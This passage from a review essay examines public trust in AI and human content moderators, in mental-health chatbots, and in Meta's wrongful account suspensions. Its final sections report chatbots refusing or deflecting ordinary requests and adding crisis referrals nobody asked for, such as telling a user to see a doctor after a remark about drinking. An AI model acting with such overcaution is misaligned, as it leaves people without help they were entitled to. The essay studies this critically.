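The one clear effect of the label was on transparency, where the algorithm scored higher than the human if the notice gave no specific reason. The average ratings, again out of seven, were:

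| Notice | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| No specific reason | 4.90 | 4.66 |
| Link to the guidelines | 5.00 | 5.02 |
| Specific reason | 5.26 | 5.33 |

Surprisingly, people found an unexplained decision by an algorithm more transparent than an unexplained decision by John. Perhaps they assumed that an algorithm applies a written rule, whereas a person might act on a whim. Or the name "ModerHate", unlike "John", may have given them a clue about what the moderator looks for. That would explain why the algorithm's advantage vanished as soon as the notice supplied more information. An experiment with a neutrally named algorithm could show which explanation is right.

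Linking to the guidelines lowered trust by about a quarter of a point compared with giving no reason, and made the outcome seem less fair, mostly when the algorithm was the moderator. Giving a specific reason raised transparency but did little to increase trust in the algorithm.

These results fit those from the simulated network better than they first appear to. Gonçalves and colleagues had pretested their posts to make sure people recognised them as hateful or profane, so participants saw a moderator get an easy case right. Ozanne and colleagues also found little difference when the harassment was clear. Their participants doubted the AI in the hard cases, which the larger experiment didn't include.

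### Distrust of people as a reason to trust AI

In their later paper, Molina and Sundar found that the more people distrusted other humans, the more they trusted AI to classify posts. One might expect people who are suspicious of others to be suspicious of software too.

Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* describes a study whose participants believed they were helping to test a moderation system in development. They read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, saw one of four posts, and learned how the system had classified it and who had made the decision. They then answered questions about themselves. Conservatives also tended to trust AI moderation more, which the researchers think may come from distrust of the mainstream media and social media companies. "Power users", people with extensive experience with information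 technology, trusted it less because they doubted that machines can detect nuance in language.

If this is right, trust in an AI moderator depends partly on how users view the human moderators. A user who thinks a platform's staff are biased against them may welcome a machine without an opinion on its accuracy. That would be a weak basis for trust, because the same company chooses the machine's training examples and sets its threshold. Lee and See's point that automation embodies its designers' intentions applies here.

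The two papers probably analyse the same people, since both report 676 participants, the same three types of moderator and the same two kinds of content. They therefore provide less evidence than two separate studies would. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to be conservative or suspicious, and they asked about these traits after the demonstration, which might have influenced some of the answers.

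### Whether the label still matters

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review by Qin, Lu and colleagues of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, helps to explain why experiments on human and machine judges disagree. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, coders rated each task on whether people see AI as more capable than humans at it and whether it calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI when they saw it as more capable and the task needed no personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Otherwise, they preferred a human. For example, AI performs well at diagnosing skin cancer, but people still want a doctor because they want someone to consider their own case.

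In this scheme, removing an obvious slur looks like sales forecasting. Deciding whether a particular person meant a sentence as a joke, or whether someone's message about death is a warning, looks more like the diagnosis. If this is right, we would expect people to be least willing to accept a machine's judgement when intent is hardest to read. The simulated social network showed roughly this pattern.

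*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effects from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to the human alternative, by 0.21 of a standard deviation. This difference is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one judging a human would give the higher rating about 56% of the time. The aversion was stronger for robots than for AI assistants or plain algorithms, and weaker in more realistic studies. It had almost disappeared in the most recent years, particularly for judgements of competence.

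Newer experiments also suggest that the label is having less effect. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) found that people noticed whether a source was human or AI but didn't consistently evaluate it differently. A difference appeared only among people who scored high on the machine heuristic, and that result came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs replicating. In *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 291 American adults judged AI and human fact-checkers. Their trust was correlated with how strongly the interface prompted the positive machine heuristic, but people who already trusted a fact-checker may have been more willing to call it accurate.

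None of this shows directly whether the results of the moderation experiments still hold. Gonçalves and colleagues collected their data in April 2020, and the other experiments also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People now rely heavily on chatbots for advice, sometimes from the first question they ask. Those who have seen a language model explain a pun may no longer assume that machines miss nuance, but they may also have seen one invent a court case, which could make them trust it less.

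### Confiding in a machine

In content moderation, people mostly doubt machines because of what machines can't understand. In mental health, the same limitation can be attractive, because someone ashamed of how they feel may prefer a listener they think has no opinion of them. Santa Clara University's *Can AI Really Care?* describes research in which users wanted accessible, non-judgemental support above all. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people most often turned to AI because they didn't want to burden others.

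That wish may rest on a mistaken view of other people. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people hesitate to ask for support because they underestimate how willing and helpful others would be. Some people may therefore confide in a chatbot because they trust their friends too little, whatever they think of the chatbot.

Raveendhran and Foulk found that people expected AI to be less judgmental than humans but also less empathetic. In their pilot study, 199 working American adults rated the capacity of each to judge people negatively and to show empathy, on scales from 1 to 7. Humans scored 6.20 for judging and 6.41 for empathy, while AI scored 3.76 and 2.69.

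Six experiments with 3,341 people then tested the consequences. In the first, 600 participants imagined arriving late to their job at a university bookstore because of a traffic jam, and heard a recording of a rude telling-off. They wrote about it to a coworker or an AI system and heard the same supportive reply, but those who thought it came from AI worried less about how they had come across. Their fear of negative evaluation averaged 3.00 out of 5, against 3.45 for those who thought a coworker had replied. The AI group also reported less anxiety and stress. In the second experiment, the human was either a coworker or a stranger at a support hotline, and people feared the AI's judgement less than that of either human.

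The third experiment used real events and real replies. Each of 448 participants described a recent bad encounter, such as one with a rude stranger in a restaurant, and received one reply, either from another participant or from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Fear was again lower with the AI (1.39 versus 1.74), though both scores were near the bottom of the scale. This time the two groups didn't differ significantly in mood, anxiety or stress. Raveendhran and Foulk infer a benefit from a statistical association between less fear and less distress, which is weaker evidence than an overall improvement would have been.

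The researchers also counted words expressing negative emotion, anxiety, anger and sadness, and found no significant difference between messages written to AI and those written to a human. In a later experiment, participants said they could express negative feelings more freely with AI, but this doesn't show that they disclosed more.

Low expectations also raised the chatbot's ratings. In the fourth experiment, all 499 participants talked to the same GPT-4o chatbot, but half believed they were talking to a trained hotline worker. On a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected", the chatbot scored 71.9 when people knew it was AI and 65.5 when they thought it was human. People who find a chatbot surprisingly kind may trust it with more than they had planned, but its kindness is not evidence that it can recognise a person in danger.

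### Why people can also find a chatbot judgemental

The best-known result on this subject seems to contradict all of that. In *Judgmental Bot* (*MIS Quarterly*, December 2025), Raimi, Kim, Ayabakan and Dennis tested the common assumption that people would open up to a chatbot because it can't judge them. The study had nearly 2,000 participants, according to TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental*. They rated the chatbot as more judgemental than a human professional.

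Temple University's *Study questions whether chatbots are more judgmental than their human counterparts* (2025) describes four experiments with between 290 and 1,105 participants. Participants watched videos of the same conversation between a patient and an agent, but some believed that the agent was human and others that it was AI. The researchers then interviewed 41 people to find out why a chatbot might seem judgemental. On average, participants rated the chatbot as more judgemental than the human. TechTarget reports that they "overwhelmingly" saw the chatbot that way, but a higher average doesn't mean that most people felt it was judging the patient.

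Ayabakan (2025) reports that the perception reduced people's stated willingness to use the service, disclose information and follow the agent's recommendations. In the terms used for trust in automation, a belief about the system changed people's intended reliance on it before they had seen it make an error.

The apparent conflict largely comes from two meanings of the word "judge". Raveendhran and Foulk asked participants whether they worried about the impression they had made, while Ayabakan and colleagues found that people used "judgemental" to mean drawing conclusions too quickly, without properly understanding the problem. Someone can believe that a chatbot won't despise them and still expect it to decide too quickly what is wrong with them. The grieving woman in the invented case might have felt safe from its contempt when she typed the sentence about her brother, but it still reached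 a hasty conclusion.

So the two results may both reflect a belief that machines have no inner life. If a machine has none, it has no reason to think badly of anybody, but it also has no experience to help it understand them. Ayabakan told Temple University that people judge such agents for what they can't do and humans for what they do.

Other differences between the studies could matter. *Judgmental Bot* studied mental health screening, where the agent's job is to assess the patient. Raveendhran and Foulk studied comfort after minor slights and don't claim that their findings extend to serious distress. The studies also compared AI with humans in different roles, and people may expect a mental health professional to be less judgemental than a coworker. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants also feared a hotline worker's judgement more than the AI's. An experiment that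 compared comfort with screening, using both meanings of "judge" in each, would show how much each difference contributes.

People can prefer a chatbot's answers and still want a human therapist. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants preferred answers from language models to human-written ones and weren't good at telling them apart, but 74% said they would rather go to a human therapist if they needed support. Therapists in the study were reluctant to recommend language models for anything beyond general information.

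*Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan and Doherty, 2025) also reports that professionals were wary. Eight people, including crisis line volunteers and trainee psychotherapists, played the part of their own clients in conversations with two chatbots, Wysa and Replika. Their trust scores were medium to low, and they objected to generic replies and to the risk that users would become dependent. They had at least used the systems they were rating, but eight people are too few to represent professionals in general, and Moylan and Doherty recruited them in mid-2023, so the chatbots they tried are now old.

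### Judging somebody else's case

Most participants in the other experiments had nothing at stake. They saw a stranger's post being removed or a fictional patient talking to a chatbot. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, they probably weren't trusting anything. They were predicting how trustworthy a system would seem if it mattered to them.

Gonçalves and colleagues warn against applying their findings to people whose posts a moderator has removed. They cite the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influences other people more than oneself, which may make bystanders more supportive of removing offensive content than its writers are. A bystander also doesn't know what the writer meant, so they may think a mistaken removal was correct.

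Qin and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap in their review. A recruiter may see sorting job applications as an impersonal task that AI does well, while the applicants consider it very personal and resent a machine doing it. The same is probably true of moderation, so these experiments are likely to overstate how readily people would accept an automated judgement of their own words.

In mental health, the bias may run in the other direction. The people who found the chatbot judgemental were watching someone else's conversation, whereas Raveendhran and Foulk's participants received the support themselves and feared judgement less. An observer sees a machine questioning a depressed patient, while the person typing may mostly notice that nobody they know will find out.

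## When moderation removes harmless posts and accounts

People whose posts have been removed are harder to study than bystanders, because researchers have to reach them while they still remember what happened. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) did this on Reddit in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* Reddit has more than a million communities, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators, many of whom use automated tools. For seven days the researchers collected random samples of recent posts, waited three hours, checked which ones moderators had removed and sent a survey to the writers of those posts. About 8% of those contacted replied, giving 907 usable responses. People who felt aggrieved may have been more likely to answer.

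The researchers didn't try to determine whether the removals were mistaken, since outsiders don't know each community's norms. The survey therefore measures how people react to having a post removed, whether or not they had broken a rule.

### Surprise and confusion

About 73% of respondents said that when they posted, they had not suspected their post would be removed, while 13% said they had. About 60% thought the removal was unfair, and 24% thought it was fair. In their written comments, 37% said they didn't understand why the post had been removed, while 18% accepted that removing it was appropriate.

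The 60% were probably not all victims of false alarms. Meta's precision figures imply that roughly one in eleven of its enforcement actions is a mistake. Reddit's volunteers may make more mistakes than that, but probably not so many that most of their removals are mistakes under their own rules. Many people who feel wronged have probably broken a rule they didn't know about or interpret differently. This may make little difference to their trust in the system, because they experience the removal as an error either way.

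The longer people had spent writing a post, the less fair they thought its removal was and the less likely they were to say they would post in that community again. One autistic respondent, who had posted in a community about disability, explained that it took a lot of effort to write in a way others would receive well, and that now nobody would see the post or reply with advice.

Surprisingly, people who said they had read the rules before posting thought the removal less fair. A one-standard-deviation increase in how strongly they agreed that they had read the rules was associated with a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations in their fairness rating. Jhaver and colleagues point out that some rules are subjective or hard to follow, and that some respondents insisted they had followed them. Someone who checks the rules first has more reason to think the moderator made a mistake. If that explains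 the result, mistaken removals damage trust most among the most conscientious users.

Whether people feel wronged by a removal is a poor guide to whether they intend to post there again. How long the post took to write, whether the writer expected the removal and whether they noticed it, together with background characteristics such as age, accounted for 22% of the variation in fairness ratings but only 3% of the variation in whether people expected to post there again. Overall, 43% thought they probably would post again and 34% thought they probably wouldn't.

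### Theories about how the system works

People who get no reason for a removal tend to come up with one. Researchers call these explanations folk theories, meaning informal ideas about what a technical system does that people use to decide how to deal with it. Jhaver and colleagues found that Reddit users who had received no notice of a removal made up theories about how moderation worked, and that these theories reinforced their negative attitudes. In an earlier study that Jhaver worked on, Airbnb hosts' theories about the site's search algorithm made them anxious and often led them to spend time on useless countermeasures.

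Reddit users could easily form their own theories about removals, because the site didn't automatically tell people that a moderator had removed their post. The post still appeared on the writer's own profile page. In the survey, 42% of respondents learned of the removal only when the researchers wrote to them.

The same secrecy causes people to suspect removals that never happened. Reddit also uses shadowbanning, which hides everything a user posts from everyone else without telling them. A user whose posts get no replies can't easily tell whether they are shadowbanned or whether others saw the posts and didn't respond. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) investigates these false suspicions using a little-known Reddit community where a bot tells anyone who posts whether they are shadowbanned. Researchers can use the bot's answers to compare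 what people believe a moderation system did to them with what it did, which is rarely possible in this field. The comparison covers only people who had heard of the community and were willing to ask there in public.

Folk theories about moderation are hard to correct through experience. Suppose a filter wrongly removes one in ten of a user's harmless posts, more or less at random. After losing a post that contained the word "kill", the user starts to write "k1ll", and the next three posts stay up. All three would have stayed up 73% of the time with the ordinary spelling (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but the user now seems to have good evidence that the new spelling works. To test the theory properly, they would have to keep posting the original word as well and risk another penalty.

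Some folk theories are correct. Meta's screening for hostile speech took down sarcastic posts about abortion, at least one of which contained the word "kill". A user who concluded from this that the system reacts to violent words even when they are part of a joke would have been roughly right.

### Changing words, posting less and leaving

People who have a theory about why posts are removed may respell a risky word or replace it with a substitute, such as "unalive" for "kill". They may also stop writing about the subject, post less or leave the platform. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which moderation encouraged coded language and discouraged participation.

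Coded language gets both harmless and harmful posts past a crude filter. For example, Ash's classifier didn't flag messages from the user who wrote about self-harm in a private code. If developers teach the classifier the code, people who adopted it to talk safely about grief or the news will set off false alarms again, and will presumably invent another.

Zhou and colleagues examined what Reddit users did after a removal, using 11.8 million moderation events involving 9.3 million users between 2021 and 2025. They compared removals announced by bots, by individual moderators and by shared accounts that represent a community's whole moderation team. For each user, they divided the number of posts after the removal by the number before it, counting the removed post in the earlier total. They converted the logarithm of this ratio into a probability of self-censorship. A user who went from 19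 posts to three would get a probability of about 50%, while one who kept posting at the same rate would get about 6%.

Self-censorship by this measure was lowest after removals by bots and highest after removals by team accounts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a faceless institution may discourage people more than a machine does. Perhaps people take a bot's decision less personally. But moderators may leave bots the simplest problems, such as a missing tag in a title, which users can fix in seconds. Zhou and colleagues compared different kinds of violation, but nobody randomly assigned the removals to bots and humans, so other differences between the cases could still explain the result.

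In the survey by Jhaver and colleagues, whether people thought a bot or a human had explained the removal made no significant difference to their fairness ratings or their intention to post again. But only 72 respondents thought a human had written the explanation, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference.

A drop in posting may not be "self-censorship", since people also post less when they are busy, bored or annoyed. "Compliance" is an even less reliable label, because Zhou and colleagues apply it to anyone who neither cuts back sharply nor keeps attracting moderation. That includes someone who switches to coded spelling and never gets caught again. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether people who carry on posting have accepted the rules or learned to get around them. A platform that looked only at these numbers could mistake evasion for trust.

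Removing posts seems to teach some people to post better. The University of Florida describes a study of about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts. In that study, users whose posts moderators had removed later broke fewer rules and wrote better posts, measured partly by other users' votes. The votes are useful evidence because merely learning to evade a filter would not obviously make someone's posts more popular. Users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed. But researchers can only assess later posts by people who kept posting, so the average leaves out those who left in disgust.

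None of these studies examines mistaken removals separately from correct ones. The difference matters because someone whose harmless joke is removed has no rule violation to learn from, and can only learn to stop making that kind of joke.

### Why some groups may lose more posts

A moderation system can make few mistakes on average and still make many about a particular group. For example, a classifier trained on posts in which "dyke" was usually an insult will tend to flag posts by lesbians who use the word about themselves, even if nobody intended it to.

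An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. If a platform has ten million harmless posts, 200,000 of them from members of a minority, and its system wrongly removes 0.1% of the majority's posts and 0.4% of the minority's, the overall rate is 0.106%. The company could truthfully report an error rate of about 0.1%, even though harmless posts from the minority were four times as likely to be removed as everyone else's. Members of the minority would also hear about these removals from one another. Their folk theory that the platform singles them out would be correct in that they lose harmless posts at a higher rate, even if the platform did not intend it.

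Detecting such a gap requires counting both the harmless posts that each group published and the ones it lost. Campaign groups usually have data only on the removed posts. Fortune (2025) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected close to 100 examples of platforms taking down posts about abortion, to understand how widespread the problem was and draw attention to it. The examples show that providers, advocacy groups and individuals have all lost posts this way, but they can't show that abortion posts are removed more often than posts about other medical procedures, such as knee surgery.

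Counts over time have a similar weakness. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. Meta may have taken down far more accounts, but more people may also have reported takedowns to the group because it had become better known.

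### The wrongful bans of 2026

Losing an account is much worse than losing a post, especially for people who earn their living from it. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells cases from the *New York Times*. In one, Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. One night in March, Hanson woke to a message saying that Meta had flagged the accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. Her husband compared it to someone closing their shop overnight.

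Athenia Rodney, who had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. The system may therefore have identified the material correctly, but Meta still accused an innocent person of a very serious offense. Meta also restored one influencer's account, banned it again within days over copyright and then restored it a second time. That person would struggle to work out what would lead to another ban.

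More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. People can sign without having been wrongly banned, so the number indicates how widespread the concern is but is weak evidence of the error rate.

Constantin's title blames AI, and so do many users. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts that the *Times* asked about. If that is true, these cases don't count against the newer language models. They also don't support Meta's claim that the new models make fewer mistakes than human reviewers, because that claim doesn't compare the models with the older tools. The distinction hardly matters for the Hansons, who had to trust the whole process whichever program made the decision.

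Meta employees who spoke to the *Guardian* in November blamed the staff cuts as well as the software. Harrison Dupré reports that they described "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee tried to reach certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said that even people who know somebody at Meta now struggle to get a difficult case fixed. Meta cited its test results in response and said that people can appeal.

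### The No Kings suspension

In October 2026, two of Meta's mistakes affected political campaigners in the United States just before the midterm elections. One involved No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump. On 17 October, it held events around the country to encourage early voting. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, when the protests were at their height. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and organisers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m.

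Just after 6 p.m., Meta's spokesman Andy Stone apologised. He said the account had triggered an automated system because it posted, shared or commented very frequently. The coalition replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours.

The next day Stone gave a different explanation, saying that Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. Instagram's engineers had traced the suspension to this "reading" activity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026).

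In both explanations, software reacted to unusual activity, so Meta may simply have investigated further and corrected a hasty first answer. But the first explanation was easier for the coalition to check. It knew how often it had posted, so it could reject that explanation immediately. To check the second, it would need to see Meta's records and know what every tool connected to the account had been doing. Outsiders mostly have to take the second explanation on trust, although the first gave them a reason to doubt Meta.

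Ten days later, Meta suspended an Instagram page belonging to Angie Nixon, a Democrat running for the Senate in Florida. Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*, reports that the page, which Nixon's campaign was using to reach Latino voters, disappeared while the campaign was posting from a rally. Instagram's message cited its rules on "account integrity". Meta restored the page by early the next morning and again blamed an error. The 50501 Movement, an activist group, argued that the earlier suspension of No Kings suggested this one was not a mistake.

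The public evidence doesn't show that a system misread anyone's words in either case. Meta attributed the No Kings suspension to a pattern of activity that looked like a bot's. Campaigners still took the suspensions as judgements on their political speech, and the advocacy group Common Cause called the first one "an alarming act of corporate censorship". No Kings (2026) urged supporters to follow it on platforms that Meta doesn't own, but it kept its Instagram account, so its reliance on Meta fell much less than its trust in the company.

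The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. It asked why No Kings wasn't in cross-check, a programme that lets Meta designate important civic groups so that a person reviews decisions about them before they take effect. The Board treated the suspension as a serious and avoidable failure of competence.

### The dispute in Brazil

In Brazil, President Lula's campaign went to the electoral court on 10 October and accused Meta of favouring Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*). In its filings, the campaign alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also complained about automatic translation, which had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner ("presidiário") into one calling him a future president.

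Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally and threatened to fine it 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta later listed 17 measures it had taken, including human review within two hours whenever its systems automatically restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account. Bolsonaro's campaign then complained of unfair treatment too. Lula won the runoff on 25 October, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

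Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined Meta's explanation. The argument has some force, because random faults would probably affect similar campaigns about equally. But technical faults aren't always random. The Oversight Board says that in Lula's case, Meta enforced its fraud rules too aggressively against advertising accounts. If the software was more likely to wrongly flag one campaign's pattern of buying adverts as fraud, that campaign would suffer more errors even if no one at Meta intended it.

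Part of the disagreement is about what "bias" means. Meta denies that it intended to favour a candidate, but the court required equal treatment, which Meta could fail to provide by accident. Both the denial and the complaint could therefore be justified. A voter who hears only that Meta "blamed technical errors" can't tell whether the company has answered the charge of intentional favouritism or the charge of unequal treatment.

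### When people read an error as bias

People don't always assume the worst. In September 2026, half of the Facebook adverts for Sherrod Brown's Senate campaign in Ohio stopped running for 48 hours, shortly before early voting. In *A technical glitch on Facebook just cost us thousands*, Brown (2026) called it the campaign's worst setback of the year, but admitted not knowing the cause and accused nobody. The harm was similar to Nixon's or greater. One difference is that Brown received no notice, whereas Nixon received a message saying that the account had broken a rule, which makes a fault look like a deliberate judgement.

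Suspicion that a removal was deliberate can also fade. In 2024, Facebook blocked links to the *Kansas Reflector*, a small non-profit news site that had published an article critical of Meta, and labelled the site a security risk. Many readers saw this as censorship, particularly because Meta restored most of the site's links before those to the critical article. Techdirt (2024) thought an error more likely, reasoning that nobody senior at Meta would care about a mildly negative article from a small outlet in Kansas. Techdirt's *Kansas Reflector Mostly Admits That Meta’s Blocking Of Their Site Wasn’t Deliberate* explains how several signals, each innocent alone, could together have pushed the site over a threshold. Such an explanation can persuade people because it covers the suspicious details as well as the error.

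Facebook blocked people from sharing an article by Gil Duran that criticised figures in the technology industry. Latin Times reports that Meta's support team first told Duran that the company might restrict such topics as sensitive. A spokesperson then said that this was false and that automated systems had mistaken the article for spam. Duran remained sceptical. The support team had already described a deliberate policy, which made the later denial harder to believe.

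In these cases, people seem more likely to infer bias when the company has an apparent motive, when the error comes at a damaging moment, when similar errors have hit the same side before, and when the company's explanation changes. Journalists chose these cases because they were newsworthy, so the cases can suggest which factors matter but not how much each contributes. An experiment could measure that by showing people the same mistaken suspension and varying only one factor, such as the timing or whether the company changed its explanation.

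Some of these cues are weaker evidence than they seem. Software that looks for bursts of activity is most likely to make a mistake when a group is busiest, so we would expect suspensions in the middle of protests from either censorship or incompetence. A list of errors against one side is also easy to compile, because Meta makes so many decisions that even a low error rate could produce striking coincidences against every political movement. Legum lists several errors that affected Trump's critics, but showing a pattern would also require counting the errors that affected Trump's supporters.

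The suspicion does have some basis, though. Fortune's *Meta bends to federal pressure, deletes ICE surveillance watchdog page* (2025) reports that Meta removed a Facebook page that tracked immigration agents in Chicago. Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, said the Justice Department had asked for the removal. Legum asked whether the administration had also contacted Meta about No Kings, and the company didn't answer. Some employees suggested to the *Guardian* that opaque AI can hide contentious decisions. Meta replied that it applies the same rules to everyone and that claims of political enforcement are "baseless".

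Outsiders have little evidence to settle the matter. The Oversight Board complains that Meta still publishes no measures of how well its enforcement works during elections. Wallace cites a similar finding from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, that platforms disclose little about how they test their automated systems. Without error rates for each side, people have to rely on what they already think of the company, and those who think well of it may misjudge its moderation as badly as those who don't.

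People lose different kinds of trust in a moderation system depending on whether they blame incompetence or bias. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, an incompetent moderator lacks ability, while a biased one lacks benevolence and integrity. Someone who blames incompetence may distrust the system only when it judges sarcasm or sudden bursts of activity, and may trust it more once it improves. Someone who blames bias has reason to doubt its other decisions too, and the company's apologies. Telling them that the new system makes fewer mistakes won't help much, because they don't believe the suspension was a mistake.

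## When a chatbot wrongly treats a user as a danger or at risk

Unlike a wrongful removal, a chatbot's mistake appears in its next reply to the user. The chatbot may refuse bluntly ("I can't help with that") or steer towards another topic. Its tone may change abruptly from friendly to impersonal. Or it may continue much as before but add a crisis referral that the user doesn't need. One reply can combine a refusal, a change of tone and a referral, and the user often has to guess what prompted it.

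### How people experience a refusal

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied refusals in conversations about mental health. In August 2025 they surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used chatbots for support and 21 were professionals such as therapists, psychiatrists and peer support workers. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

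The survey asked both groups to rate the psychological effect of refusals in written scenarios, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07, which is roughly neutral, and users gave 3.64, which is slightly harmful. This gap is weak evidence of a real disagreement. It could easily be chance, because there were so few people and their ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.70 for professionals and 1.92 for users. The groups also rated different scenarios, because users saw ones that matched their own use of chatbots and professionals saw a random selection.

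The averages also don't show how refusals usually turn out. The scenarios came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly report bad experiences, and only 13 of the 32 users had ever experienced a refusal while seeking support.

Tang and colleagues concluded from the interviews that a refusal has five phases: the user forms expectations, something triggers the refusal, the chatbot words the refusal, the chatbot refers the user elsewhere, and the user deals with what happened.

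How much a user loses when a chatbot refuses depends on what they expected from it. One man had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles and hearing acquaintances describe their wonderful conversations with it. When it wouldn't discuss something, he was angry that a friend would limit what they could talk about. A woman whose disability limits her energy, which she saves for seeing people, first used ChatGPT for administrative tasks, then began having very personal conversations with it after a parent died in an accident. Even a user who insisted that the chatbot was only a tool felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused to help during an online quarrel.

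The professionals pointed out that the rules for the relationship between therapists and patients were worked out over decades, partly in response to abuses. Chatbot users have to make up their own rules. One professional tells all her patients that she must act if she seriously fears they will kill themselves, which lets them decide what to say with that in mind. Both the professionals and the users wanted chatbots to explain their limits in a similar way before users confide in them.

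### Having your intent misread

In the second phase, several users felt the chatbot had misunderstood them. One man, talking about getting older, said he used to have a couple of drinks without feeling tired, but now one drink made him very tired. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor.

The user stopped feeling supported and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared, because the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, a failure of ability had made him doubt the system's benevolence, though an engineer might have called the same failure a minor classification error.

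Another user relied on ChatGPT for spiritual guidance and mental health support. While she was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer, it told her that it couldn't break curses for her, which she hadn't asked it to do. At other times it offered to discuss fiction instead of her religious practice. She found this insulting and blamed Western assumptions about what counts as normal. One person's account can't establish that the system is biased against her religion, but if she believes it is, she will expect the same mistake whenever she mentions her religion.

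The professionals doubted that a language model could work out why somebody was asking for something. One of them discussed a scenario where a user asked where to find methamphetamine. She understood why the chatbot had refused, but in a clinic she would have asked what the person was hoping to get from the drug. The user might have a landlord who had offered to waive their rent in exchange for it. In that case, the chatbot would have been right about what the user wanted but missed the problem they needed help with.

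Her example is a better argument against refusing immediately than against using language models, because a chatbot can ask the same question she would. The users wanted this, and the man who had mentioned his drinking suggested that the chatbot say what it thought he meant and ask whether that was right. Areias and colleagues' system already does this in ambiguous cases.

Another professional said that clinicians assess suicide risk in steps. They ask about a plan, intent, means and past attempts, and become more concerned with each yes. They may also ask the person to rate their intent from one to five. A chatbot that worked this way could reserve its strongest response for people who had given several worrying answers. It would ask the grieving woman in the invented case what she meant before giving her a hotline number.

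Asking, though, requires people to reveal more to a company, and someone with bad intentions can lie. The man who had been told to see a doctor accepted that chatbots need safeguards against people who try to trick them, but argued that most users are trying to get help. If he is right, even a fairly accurate check for malicious requests will flag mostly honest people, for the same reason that most flags for suicide risk can be false alarms.

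### What the user is left with

Users disliked blunt refusals, which made one woman feel ashamed, as if she had brought up something inappropriate. But she came to dislike gentler refusals even more. After she learned to recognise their stock phrases, she found them mixed into paragraphs that supposedly continued the conversation, and could no longer tell which parts came from the voice she trusted. With a blunt refusal, she at least knew that something she had said was "tripping the system". Users need to know when a false alarm has happened to learn which remarks set it off.

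Many refusals end with advice to seek help, and how users felt about this advice depended partly on whether they could follow it. The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend lives ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. He later thought ChatGPT had been right to send him for help and wished he had listened earlier. The woman with a disability was afraid to call 988 because she believed a needless call could bring the police to her door. Suggestions to take a walk outside also upset her. The man who had mentioned his drinking felt "infantilized" at being told to see a doctor, because the advice told him nothing new.

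Most of the professionals supported referrals anyway. One admitted that a bare crisis number could make a person feel the AI was "hanging up on them". She suggested asking which of two crisis services the user would be more likely to contact, because making even that choice reminds people they have some control.

Afterwards, some users forgave the chatbot. One decided it was "just a machine trying to be safe" but still felt that nobody could help. The woman who had asked about prayer turned to Google's Gemini. Because there were only six users, all self-selected, it is unclear how common these reactions are, but they show that a person may accept the reason for a refusal and still feel abandoned. A questionnaire about trust could miss this.

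### When ChatGPT switched models mid-conversation

In September 2025 OpenAI tested a system that could temporarily switch ChatGPT to another model when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted by Willison (2025). The system selected a model for each message, so the chatbot's tone could change from one message to the next. The Decoder reported that the replacement could be a stricter model and that users could see the change only by asking ChatGPT which model was answering.

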